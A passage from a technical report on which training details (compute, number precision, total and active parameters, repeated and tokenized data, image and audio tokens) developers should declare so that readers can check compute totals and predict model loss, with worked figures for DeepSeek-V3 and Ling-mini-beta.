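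The two estimates may also agree only because one comes from the other. Developers usually calculate model FLOP utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model needs, often estimated with the 6ND rule, by the number the chips could have done at peak speed. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula returns the original 6ND total. If the developer misstated the number of parameters, both estimates would contain the same error.

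A more useful check is to calculate the utilisation implied by the declared total and judge whether it is plausible. At 20–60% of the 16-bit peak, DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours imply a total between 1.9 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Understating DeepSeek-V3's total tenfold would imply a utilisation of about 3.5%, so a reader could become suspicious at a much smaller gap.

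The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure and document their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was at the EU threshold of 10^25. The margin matters less for prediction, because a 30% error in compute changes the predicted loss of a compute-optimal model of Chinchilla's size by about 0.007. If the declaration also gives the parameter and token counts, the reader can use those in the loss formula, and the error in the FLOP total has no effect.

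Specialists disagree about which method is better. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any technique and protects trade secrets. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has enough information, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation figure that the hardware method needs. For predicting capability, the architecture method has the advantage of using the same inputs as the loss formula, so the hardware record is most useful as a check.

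### How training works with 16, 8 and 4 bits

Precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. In a floating-point format, one bit gives the sign, some bits set the scale, and the rest hold the digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, has 7 bits for the digits, while the 8-bit format used for DeepSeek-V3 has 3. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values. Shorter numbers need less memory, and halving the number of bits usually lets chips process them about twice as fast.

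Small rounding errors can build up. A few very large values can also force a developer to stretch the scale so far that small values round to zero. To limit this, DeepSeek-AI gave each group of 128 activations, and each 128 × 128 block of weights, its own scale.

When an H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the products, it keeps only about 14 bits of precision in the running sum. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek-AI therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the output layer, in 16-bit or 32-bit formats.

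Before the main run, DeepSeek-AI tested this approach on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training, which DeepSeek-AI considers within normal random variation. At a loss of 2, that is a difference of at most 0.005, about as much as Chinchilla's loss would rise with a sixth less compute.

Training with 4 bits has since worked at a moderately large scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout training, and its accuracy was similar on most benchmarks. By the 6ND rule, this run used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Erben and colleagues propose. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) compares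 4-bit training recipes on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions apply to larger production runs or to post-training.

### Should a 4-bit operation count the same as a 16-bit one?

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, as does Epoch AI in its database. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore report up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips in the same time. If each 8-bit operation contributed much less to the model's ability, the total would make the model look stronger than it is.

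Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to measure this effect. They trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits and found that lower precision affected the loss as if the model had fewer parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the numbers of bits used for the weights, the activations and the stored values used in attention. Each γ is a fitted constant for how sensitive that part of the model is to reduced precision. N_eff replaces N in the Chinchilla formula. At Chinchilla's size, a 10% fall in effective parameters would raise the loss by about 0.003.

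The formula is useful for thinking about precision, but its constants are a poor guide to current large models. Kumar and colleagues checked it on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and reduced precision only in the forward pass. Training methods have also improved. *QuEST* (2025) used a similar formula with a better rounding method and found that about 4 bits gave the best trade-off between loss and model size.

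The penalty for lower precision depends so much on the training method that a fixed discount for each format would soon become inaccurate. Counting operations equally is reasonable for 16-bit and 8-bit training, where the measured differences are small. It is less certain for 4-bit training at the largest scales, where a developer could help by reporting the loss of a smaller model trained in both 4-bit and higher precision.

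Erben and colleagues also support equal counting, but make an exception for BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights. They suggest that its compute estimate could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They base this on its operations using about 38 times less energy, not on a count of operations. A developer could then cut its declared total 38-fold without a matching fall in the model's capability. Keeping the coefficient at 6 and stating the numerical format would avoid this.

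The precision of the released model also matters. Developers often round the weights to fewer bits after training to make the model cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding harms models more when they were trained on more tokens per parameter, and that extra training data can eventually make the rounded model worse. A loss measured before rounding may therefore understate the loss of the version people use.

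### The fields to declare

The table below lists what a reader needs to repeat the calculation, filled in for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

| Field | Entry for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Chip type and number | 2,048 NVIDIA H800 |
| Chip-hours | 2.664 million |
| Number formats | 8-bit for most matrix multiplication; 16-bit or 32-bit for attention, the output layer and some smaller parts |
| Peak speed used in the calculation | 989 trillion FLOP per second (16-bit) |
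| Measured utilisation | 38.9% model FLOP utilisation |
| Recomputation | Partial; left out of the total |
| Operations per token | 250 billion at a length of 4,096 tokens |
| Method | Operations per token × 14.8 trillion tokens, checked against chip-hours |
| Total | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Error range | 3.3 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how attention is counted |

Each training stage needs its own entries, since the text length, number format and utilisation can change between stages. After pre-training, DeepSeek-AI used 119,000 chip-hours to teach the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. If utilisation stayed the same, that stage added about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the pre-training total. The 6ND rule would be least reliable for that stage, because attention makes up a much larger share of the computation in long texts.

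## Declaring parameters, tokens and expert structure

Training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure. The European Commission lists this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for predicting a model's ability, because the same figure can result from splits between the two that are far more extreme than those of Gopher and Chinchilla.

### A small model trained on 36 trillion tokens

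The Commission's own list of examples includes a language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (600 × 10^6) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal model. The table below gives the losses that the two versions of the Chinchilla formula predict for this model, another model from the Commission's list and two hypothetical compute-optimal models.

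| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million (Commission) | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| 3.8 billion (Commission) | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| 33 billion (hypothetical) | 660 billion | 20 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 7.3 billion (hypothetical) | 147 billion | 20 | 6.4 × 10^21 | 2.18 | 2.17 |

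With the published constants, a compute-optimal model would match the 600-million-parameter model with about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute. With the corrected constants, it would need about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, an eightieth. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model has a lower predicted loss than the 600-million-parameter model, although its training took only 58% as much compute.

The difference affects how the Commission classifies these models. The 600-million-parameter model is above the 10^23 FLOP guideline for general-purpose models, while the 3.8-billion-parameter model is below it. But the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions.

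According to the formula, the smallest model has a parameter penalty of 0.42, which more data cannot reduce. With the published constants, its loss would stay above 2.11 even with unlimited text.

These calculations apply the formula far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Besiroglu and colleagues describe the original runs as covering 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) puts the highest ratio in those runs at about 100 tokens per parameter. The 600-million-parameter model is within the range for size, but its training used 72 times as many tokens as the longest run, and its ratio of tokens to parameters is about 600 times the highest one.

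### Why developers overtrain

Overtraining, or training beyond the compute-optimal number of tokens, saves compute overall when a model gets a lot of use. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens once deployed. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead would save 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP over the model's lifetime, or 17%.

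Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. The corrected formula implies that this took about 5.5 times the compute that an equally good compute-optimal model would need. With the published constants, which assume a greater benefit from extra data, the factor is only 1.7.

Repeated sampling is another reason to overtrain. If a user can recognise a correct answer, for example because a program passes its tests, the model can try several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 7-billion-parameter model can produce ten answers with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one of the same length. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of the ten will succeed in 89% of cases.

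*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) built this effect into a scaling law, using 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. For a fixed budget covering both training and sampling, the best models were much smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A reader therefore also needs the parameter count to estimate how much compute it would take to run the model many times.

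### Predicting the loss of an overtrained model

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula are equal and rewrote it in terms of compute and M, the number of tokens per parameter:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

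Here a, b and η are fitted constants. As compute grows, the part of the loss above E falls at the same rate for any fixed M, while changing M moves the whole curve up or down. A reader who knows C but not M therefore cannot tell which curve applies.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That run took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones combined, yet the prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss. Predictions of benchmark performance were less accurate. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted error rates on four individual tests were off by between 2% and 82%, depending on the test and the training data, although the predicted average over 17 tests was within 3%.

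Sardana and colleagues went further, training 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only their 150-million-parameter model went above 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout, but the formula overestimated the benefit of further tokens when they fitted it only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. No version of the formula fitted the longest runs of the smallest model well.

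The Commission's example has six times as many tokens per parameter as the highest ratio that Sardana and colleagues tested, so its true loss could well be higher than the formula predicts. Their fit to all 47 models implies that a model with 20 tokens per parameter would match the example's loss with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is between the results from the two versions of the Chinchilla formula. The exact figure is unreliable, but in all three fits the matching run uses at most a twentieth of the example's compute.

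### Fine-tuning after very long pre-training

These formulas predict a model's loss before fine-tuning, but most users only see the model after developers have fine-tuned it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the later versions were better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. The 3-trillion-token version was roughly level with the one trained on 1.5 trillion.

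To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and at some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of more pre-training. They did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. However, that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with over 2,000 for the smaller model.

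Later work suggests that developers can reduce the harm. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters and found that lower learning rates preserved more of their general abilities, even when the models fitted the new data equally well. They trace the problem to the way developers lower the learning rate during pre-training, which makes the loss more likely to rise sharply when the weights change slightly. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports the same decline in OLMo-1B, and a smaller one when the switch to the fine-tuning data is less abrupt. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the end of pre-training to make the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights.

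The harm from overtraining depends on the method, so a reader can't subtract a fixed penalty for it. Roberts and colleagues also found that overtrained models were harder to fine-tune, but that overtraining was still better for repeated sampling. At thousands of tokens per parameter, a reader has good reason to ask for results from the fine-tuned model as well as the loss before fine-tuning.

### How a mixture of experts works

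So far, N has meant the same thing in the formula for compute and in the formula for loss. In a mixture of experts it does not. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has an attention step, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, many smaller blocks, the experts, replace the feed-forward block in most or all layers. A small extra component, the router, sends each token to a few of them:

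1. The router calculates a score for every expert from the numbers that represent the token.
2. It selects the experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

Many designs also have shared experts, which process every token. If the router sends too many tokens to the same few experts, the others learn little. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, prevent this by adjusting the router after each training step to make it more likely to choose neglected experts.

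The total parameters include every expert. The active parameters are those that process a given token, which are the selected and shared experts plus the parts of the model outside the experts. Ling-mini-beta, a test model from Ant Group, has 384 experts per layer and one shared expert, and its router selects 12 for each token. It has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it on a trillion tokens for *Towards Greater Leverage*.

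An expert does no arithmetic for tokens the router doesn't send to it, so the 6ND rule counts only active parameters. For Ling-mini-beta, the rule gives 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Using total parameters would give 1.05 × 10^23, about 20 times too high and just above the Commission's guide figure for general-purpose models. The Commission's version of the rule uses total parameters, but only for dense models, in which every parameter processes every token.

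The active count gives the right compute, but neither the active nor the total count predicts Ling-mini-beta's loss well in a formula built for dense models. Tian and colleagues also trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same data, and its final loss differed from Ling-mini-beta's by less than 0.01. For a trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.09 for 6.1 billion parameters, 2.28 for Ling-mini-beta's active parameters and 2.03 for its total.

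### How much compute a mixture of experts saves

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models to measure the saving, which they define as the compute a dense model needs for a given loss divided by the compute a mixture of experts needs. With their fitted constants, rounded, it is:

saving = (A + 0.016)^(−k)

k = 0.076 × log₁₀(C) − 1.23 + 0.117 × log₂(G) − 0.0167 × (log₂(G))²

A is the share of experts that process each token. G is the granularity, twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and a budget of 10^22 FLOP, k is about 0.65 and the saving is about 7-fold. The comparison between Ling-mini-beta and the dense model supports this figure. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the largest budget in the experiments behind the formula, the saving is about 5-fold. At 10^25 FLOP the formula would give a saving of more than 14-fold, but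 that budget is hundreds of times larger than the one in the largest comparison.

It is uncertain whether the saving keeps growing with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged. Under those conditions, the saving would stay roughly the same at larger compute budgets.

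Sarkar and colleagues predict the loss directly, with models of up to 79 billion total parameters:

L = e + a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N_tot^γ × G^η)

N_tot is the total number of parameters, and S is the share of them that is inactive for each token. Their G is the width of the feed-forward block that the experts replace, divided by the width of one expert. The first three terms have the same form as the Chinchilla formula, and the other two are penalties for leaving parameters inactive. With their fitted constants and G = 4, raising the total parameters of a model with 1 billion active parameters from 2 billion to 20 billion lowers the predicted loss by about 0.12, whatever the number of tokens. The 6ND compute estimate stays the same, so anyone predicting loss from a declaration that omits total parameters would miss the whole improvement.

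The saving depends on several conditions:

- **Enough data:** The best mixture of experts for a given budget does less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on more tokens. In 2022, Clark and colleagues had concluded that the advantage disappears in large models. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the use of the same amount of data for every model, which left the mixtures of experts undertrained.
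- **A suitable number and size of experts:** Tian and colleagues found the lowest loss at a granularity of about 8 to 12, and worse results when the router used the experts unevenly. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which the benefit fell sharply beyond 256 experts, although Ling-mini-beta did well with 384 small ones.
- **Efficient hardware use:** The saving is in FLOP, and sparse models use chips less efficiently. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that on 512 chips their sparsest design would need 1.70 times as long per FLOP as their densest. A reader who assumed the utilisation of a dense model would therefore overestimate the compute from the chip-hours.

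*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, reports that the best share of active parameters shrinks as models grow. It names five factors that determine performance: the number of tokens, total parameters, active parameters and active experts, and the proportion of shared experts.

### Recalling facts and reasoning

Two models with the same loss may have different strengths. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) increased the number of experts while keeping the active parameters fixed, and found that the models kept getting better at memorising but stopped improving at reasoning. It also proved that experts of a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts there are, while a slightly wider dense model can solve them easily. These results suggest that total parameters are the better guide to how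 many facts a model can recall, and active parameters to how well it can reason.

The results for Ling-mini-beta fit this account only in part:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Dense, 6.1 billion | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| BBH | Varied, difficult reasoning tasks | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| Multi-LogiEval | Logic in several steps | 55.6 | 61.3 |
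| MATH | Competition mathematics | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| Average of all benchmarks | | 44.0 | 45.5 |

Ling-mini-beta has a seventh of the dense model's active parameters and scores 12 points lower on BBH, as Jelassi and colleagues would predict. But it scores about 6 points higher on logic and mathematics, and 3 points lower on everyday knowledge. The dense model is also deeper and twice as wide, so the number of active parameters may not be the only cause of these differences. For a mixture of experts, a reader should treat a prediction based on overall loss as an average, and look for a measured score on the kind of task that matters.

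### The fields for size and structure

The table below lists what a declaration must contain to support these calculations, using Ling-mini-beta as an example. For a dense model, the total and active parameter counts are equal and the expert lines stay empty.

| Field | Entry for Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 0.85 billion |
| Experts per layer | 384, plus 1 shared |
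| Experts that process each token | 12, plus 1 shared |
| Width of the model and of each expert | 2,048 and 384 |
| Tokens at each stage | 1 trillion in pre-training |
| Context length at each stage | About 8,000 tokens in pre-training |

The token count should include every pass over repeated text, because each pass takes computation. Tokens should be listed separately for each training stage, because the token-to-parameter ratio in the loss formulas covers only pre-training. The context length, the longest text the model processes at once, determines how much computation attention adds to the 6ND total.

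Raw counts are safer than ratios, because researchers define the ratios differently. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) defines sparsity as the share of experts that are inactive, whereas Sarkar and colleagues use the share of parameters that are inactive. Ling-mini-beta is 96.6% sparse by the first definition and 95.1% by the second.

The declarer should also state whether the parameter counts include the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers and takes almost no arithmetic. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares six ways of counting parameters and reports a reasonable scaling law for each. A reader can therefore use any of the six, but it has to be the one used in the formula.

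## Declaring tokens so that they can be compared: repetition, tokenizers and modalities

A token count that gives the right compute can still mislead a reader who is predicting loss, because 10 trillion tokens can contain different amounts of information. The developer may have repeated a small dataset many times. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can also produce different counts from the same text. For images, audio and video, the count depends almost entirely on the model's design.

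### What a repeated token is worth

One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 passes, or epochs. That makes about 10 trillion tokens and, by the 6ND rule, about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute figure is right, but the training data contained only 61 billion unique tokens.

The best-known way to discount repeats comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They assume that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as:

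D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. D' is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. R* is a fitted constant of about 15, so each repeat is worth roughly 6% less than the previous one. D' never exceeds U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique data, however many passes the model makes.

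Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and fitted the formula to 182 of the runs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and an identical model made one pass over 178 billion. The loss of the first was only 0.5% higher. For the Commission's 61 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
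|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 billion | 61 billion |
| 4 | 244 billion | 227 billion |
| 16 | 976 billion | 639 billion |
| 40 | 2.4 trillion | 908 billion |
| 164 | 10 trillion | 976 billion |

The 10 trillion tokens are therefore equivalent to about 1 trillion fresh ones. Using this effective token count in the corrected Chinchilla formula raises the predicted loss from 2.11 to 2.16, an increase almost twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

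### When repetition does harm

Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because in the effective-data formula extra passes can stop helping but never raise the loss. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula greatly underestimates the loss of runs that failed in this way, such as some with 44 passes.

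Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeats as fresh data and add a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. This formula explained 95% of the variation in loss on the study's own repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. It also fitted the 2023 runs better.

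The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Weight decay, one of the main defences against overfitting, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength reduced P from 0.023 to 0.007. On the 2023 runs, P was 0.003. For the Commission's example, these values give penalties of 0.16, 0.05 and 0.02. Under the Chinchilla formula, the whole benefit of having 10 trillion fresh tokens instead of 61 billion is 0.20, so the largest penalty would cancel most of it. All three penalties are extrapolations, since the experiments covered at most 16 passes in the first two cases and 64 in the third.

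The constant R* is also unstable. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted it, they got 7.8 with standard weight decay and 14 with strong weight decay. On the 2023 data they got 24, or 39 in a version that also discounts excess parameters. Depending on which value is used, the Commission's 10 trillion tokens are worth between 0.5 and 2.4 trillion.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided fitting such a constant by comparing each repeated run directly with runs on fresh data. A token's second appearance was worth 87–102% of a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about

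2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D includes the repeats. That is four to five passes for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. With R* = 15, the effective-data formula puts the same point at about 25 passes. Part of the gap may come from the training method, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. Their models were also small, with at most 361 million parameters in the main experiment.

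Other results from the same study show why an average number of passes is not enough:

- **Model size:** With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.
- **Source:** After 16 passes, the loss on computer code had risen well above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen at all.
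- **Order:** Repeating each portion of the data many times in a row was far worse than going through the whole dataset repeatedly.

### Getting more out of the same text

Developers can also train a better model on the same number of tokens, an improvement that a token count doesn't show. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that the largest ones needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that setting, larger models kept improving where they had previously overfitted. Ensembling, which averages the outputs of several independently trained models, helped further. They estimate that a developer using both methods could match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data. This estimate extrapolates to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models. But a single model with 300 million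 parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that they overtake ordinary models when both repeat the same data many times. Later work attributes most of this advantage to weak regularisation (too little protection against overfitting) in the ordinary models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds at 257 million parameters. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two kinds were roughly level.

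Hiding tokens still helps. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the data efficiency of diffusion models mainly to it. When Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary training with strong weight decay, the gain matched that from about 1.3 times as much unique data.

Rephrased text is harder to count, because every token in it is technically new. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had an existing model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and totaled about 3.7 billion, compared with 200 million in the originals. They improved training as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would have, or about 96 million extra tokens. Joining the rewrites of each document into one long document raised the factor to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations into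 each original document raised it to 1.80.

In this experiment, a declarer who counted the rewrites as unique would have reported nearly 20 times as much data as the originals contained. Declarers should therefore list rephrased text separately and state how much original text it came from.

### Near-duplicates

Even without deliberate rephrasing, large collections of text contain many documents that say almost the same thing. Developers usually remove exact copies and documents with very similar wording, but translations and paraphrases remain.

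*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a document and its translation would change a model's weights. The two changes had little in common in weak models but were much more alike in stronger ones, where the translation therefore acted more like a repeat. The same dataset can thus contain less new information for a strong model than for a weak one.

They describe the effect with a simplified formula for the number of effectively independent documents:

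n_eff = n/(1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings they are drawn from, and ρ measures how strongly the model treats documents with the same meaning as repeats. For a billion documents drawn at random from a billion equally common meanings, n_eff is 910 million if ρ is 0.1 and 670 million if ρ is 0.5.

Kazdan and colleagues also measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in a set of about 190 million educational web pages. Similarity rose steadily with sample size, then faster than the earlier trend once samples exceeded about 10 million documents. In a synthetic dataset, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size. They could not train models large enough to test the effect of paraphrases directly, so they used exact repeats as a worst case. Limiting the pool of documents barely affected small models but increasingly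 raised the loss of larger ones. A developer who extrapolates from small runs on the same pool could therefore predict too low a loss for a larger model.

There is no objective count of unique tokens, so developers should declare how they removed duplicates. Removing only exact copies can give quite a different count from removing documents with similar wording.

### How tokenizers change the count

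Most tokenizers build their vocabulary from example text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, adds the combined unit to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in several pieces.

A larger vocabulary can include longer pieces of text, so the same text needs fewer tokens. On a sample of English text, Meta measured an average of 3.17 characters per token with the Llama 2 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, and 3.94 with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 128,000. If all of a dataset of 15 trillion Llama 3 tokens resembled that sample, it would be about 18.6 trillion Llama 2 tokens. Under the 6ND rule, training a model of the same size on that text would take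 24% more FLOP with the older tokenizer.

Language can affect the token count more than vocabulary size does. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi letter three. A tokenizer built mainly from English text has few entries for Hindi, so it may split Hindi text into single letters or even bytes. At worst, one Hindi letter takes three tokens, while one token covers about four English letters.

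Moderate differences in token count have little effect on the predicted loss. Converting 15 trillion Llama 3 tokens to 18.6 trillion Llama 2 tokens lowers the corrected Chinchilla prediction by only about 0.002. If a dataset needed four times as many tokens as usual for the same content, the reader would have to divide its token count by four, which would raise the predicted loss by about 0.02.

*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter also changes with the tokenizer, while the optimal number of bytes per parameter stays almost constant. If 20 tokens per parameter were right for Llama 2's tokenizer, the equivalent for Llama 3's would be about 16.

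### Why loss per token is not comparable

A longer token contains more text, so it is harder to predict. A model with a larger vocabulary can therefore have a higher loss per token while predicting the text just as well. Bits per byte corrects for this by spreading the total loss over the bytes of the original text:

bits per byte = (loss per token/ln 2) × (tokens/bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the loss from natural logarithms to bits. In plain English text, the number of bytes is almost the same as the number of characters. The table shows two equally good models, each with 0.80 bits per byte on the same English text.

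| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Bits per byte | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.17 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| Llama 3 | 3.94 | 0.80 | 2.18 |

The tokenizers account for the entire difference of more than 0.4 in loss per token, which is over 15 times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A declared loss is therefore much more useful in bits per byte.

The comparison only works on the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Text in scripts with several bytes per letter also tends to score lower, because the bytes within a letter help to predict one another.

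Developers can even change the token count from one pass to the next. Chai and Xiong tested a tokenizer that splits words randomly each time, which produces more tokens from the same bytes. It lowered the final loss by 0.154 bits per byte over 16 passes, but raised it slightly over one to four passes. The original byte count stays the same however the tokenizer splits the text.

### Images, audio and video

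A model usually cuts an image into a grid of square patches. A small network turns the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers, which the model handles like a text token. An image of 448 × 448 pixels with patches of 14 × 14 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. Some designs merge each block of four neighbouring patches, which reduces the count to 256. Doubling the image's height and width multiplies either count by four.

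Video adds a choice of how many frames to use. The table gives the count for one hour under several possible designs.

| Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 230,000 |
| 1 | 256 | 920,000 |
| 2 | 256 | 1.8 million |
| 24 | 256 | 22 million |
| 24 | 1,024 | 88 million |

Ten trillion tokens could therefore represent 43 million hours of video or only 113,000 hours. Using more tokens per hour captures more detail, but neighbouring frames are often almost identical, so 24 times as many frames contain much less than 24 times as much information. Some designs reduce this overlap by making each patch cover several frames.

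Audio models cut sound into short slices. At 25 tokens per second, an hour of speech takes 90,000 tokens. A design with 75 slices per second and eight tokens per slice would use 2.16 million. A transcript of the same hour, at 150 words per minute, has 9,000 words.

A reader should include all these tokens when estimating compute, but only the text tokens when using the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to text. The declaration should also state whether the model learns to predict the image, audio or video tokens or only reads them as context for text. Tokens used only as context take compute but do not enter the loss directly. If a separate network processes the images first, the declaration should list its parameters and compute separately.

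### The fields for data quantity

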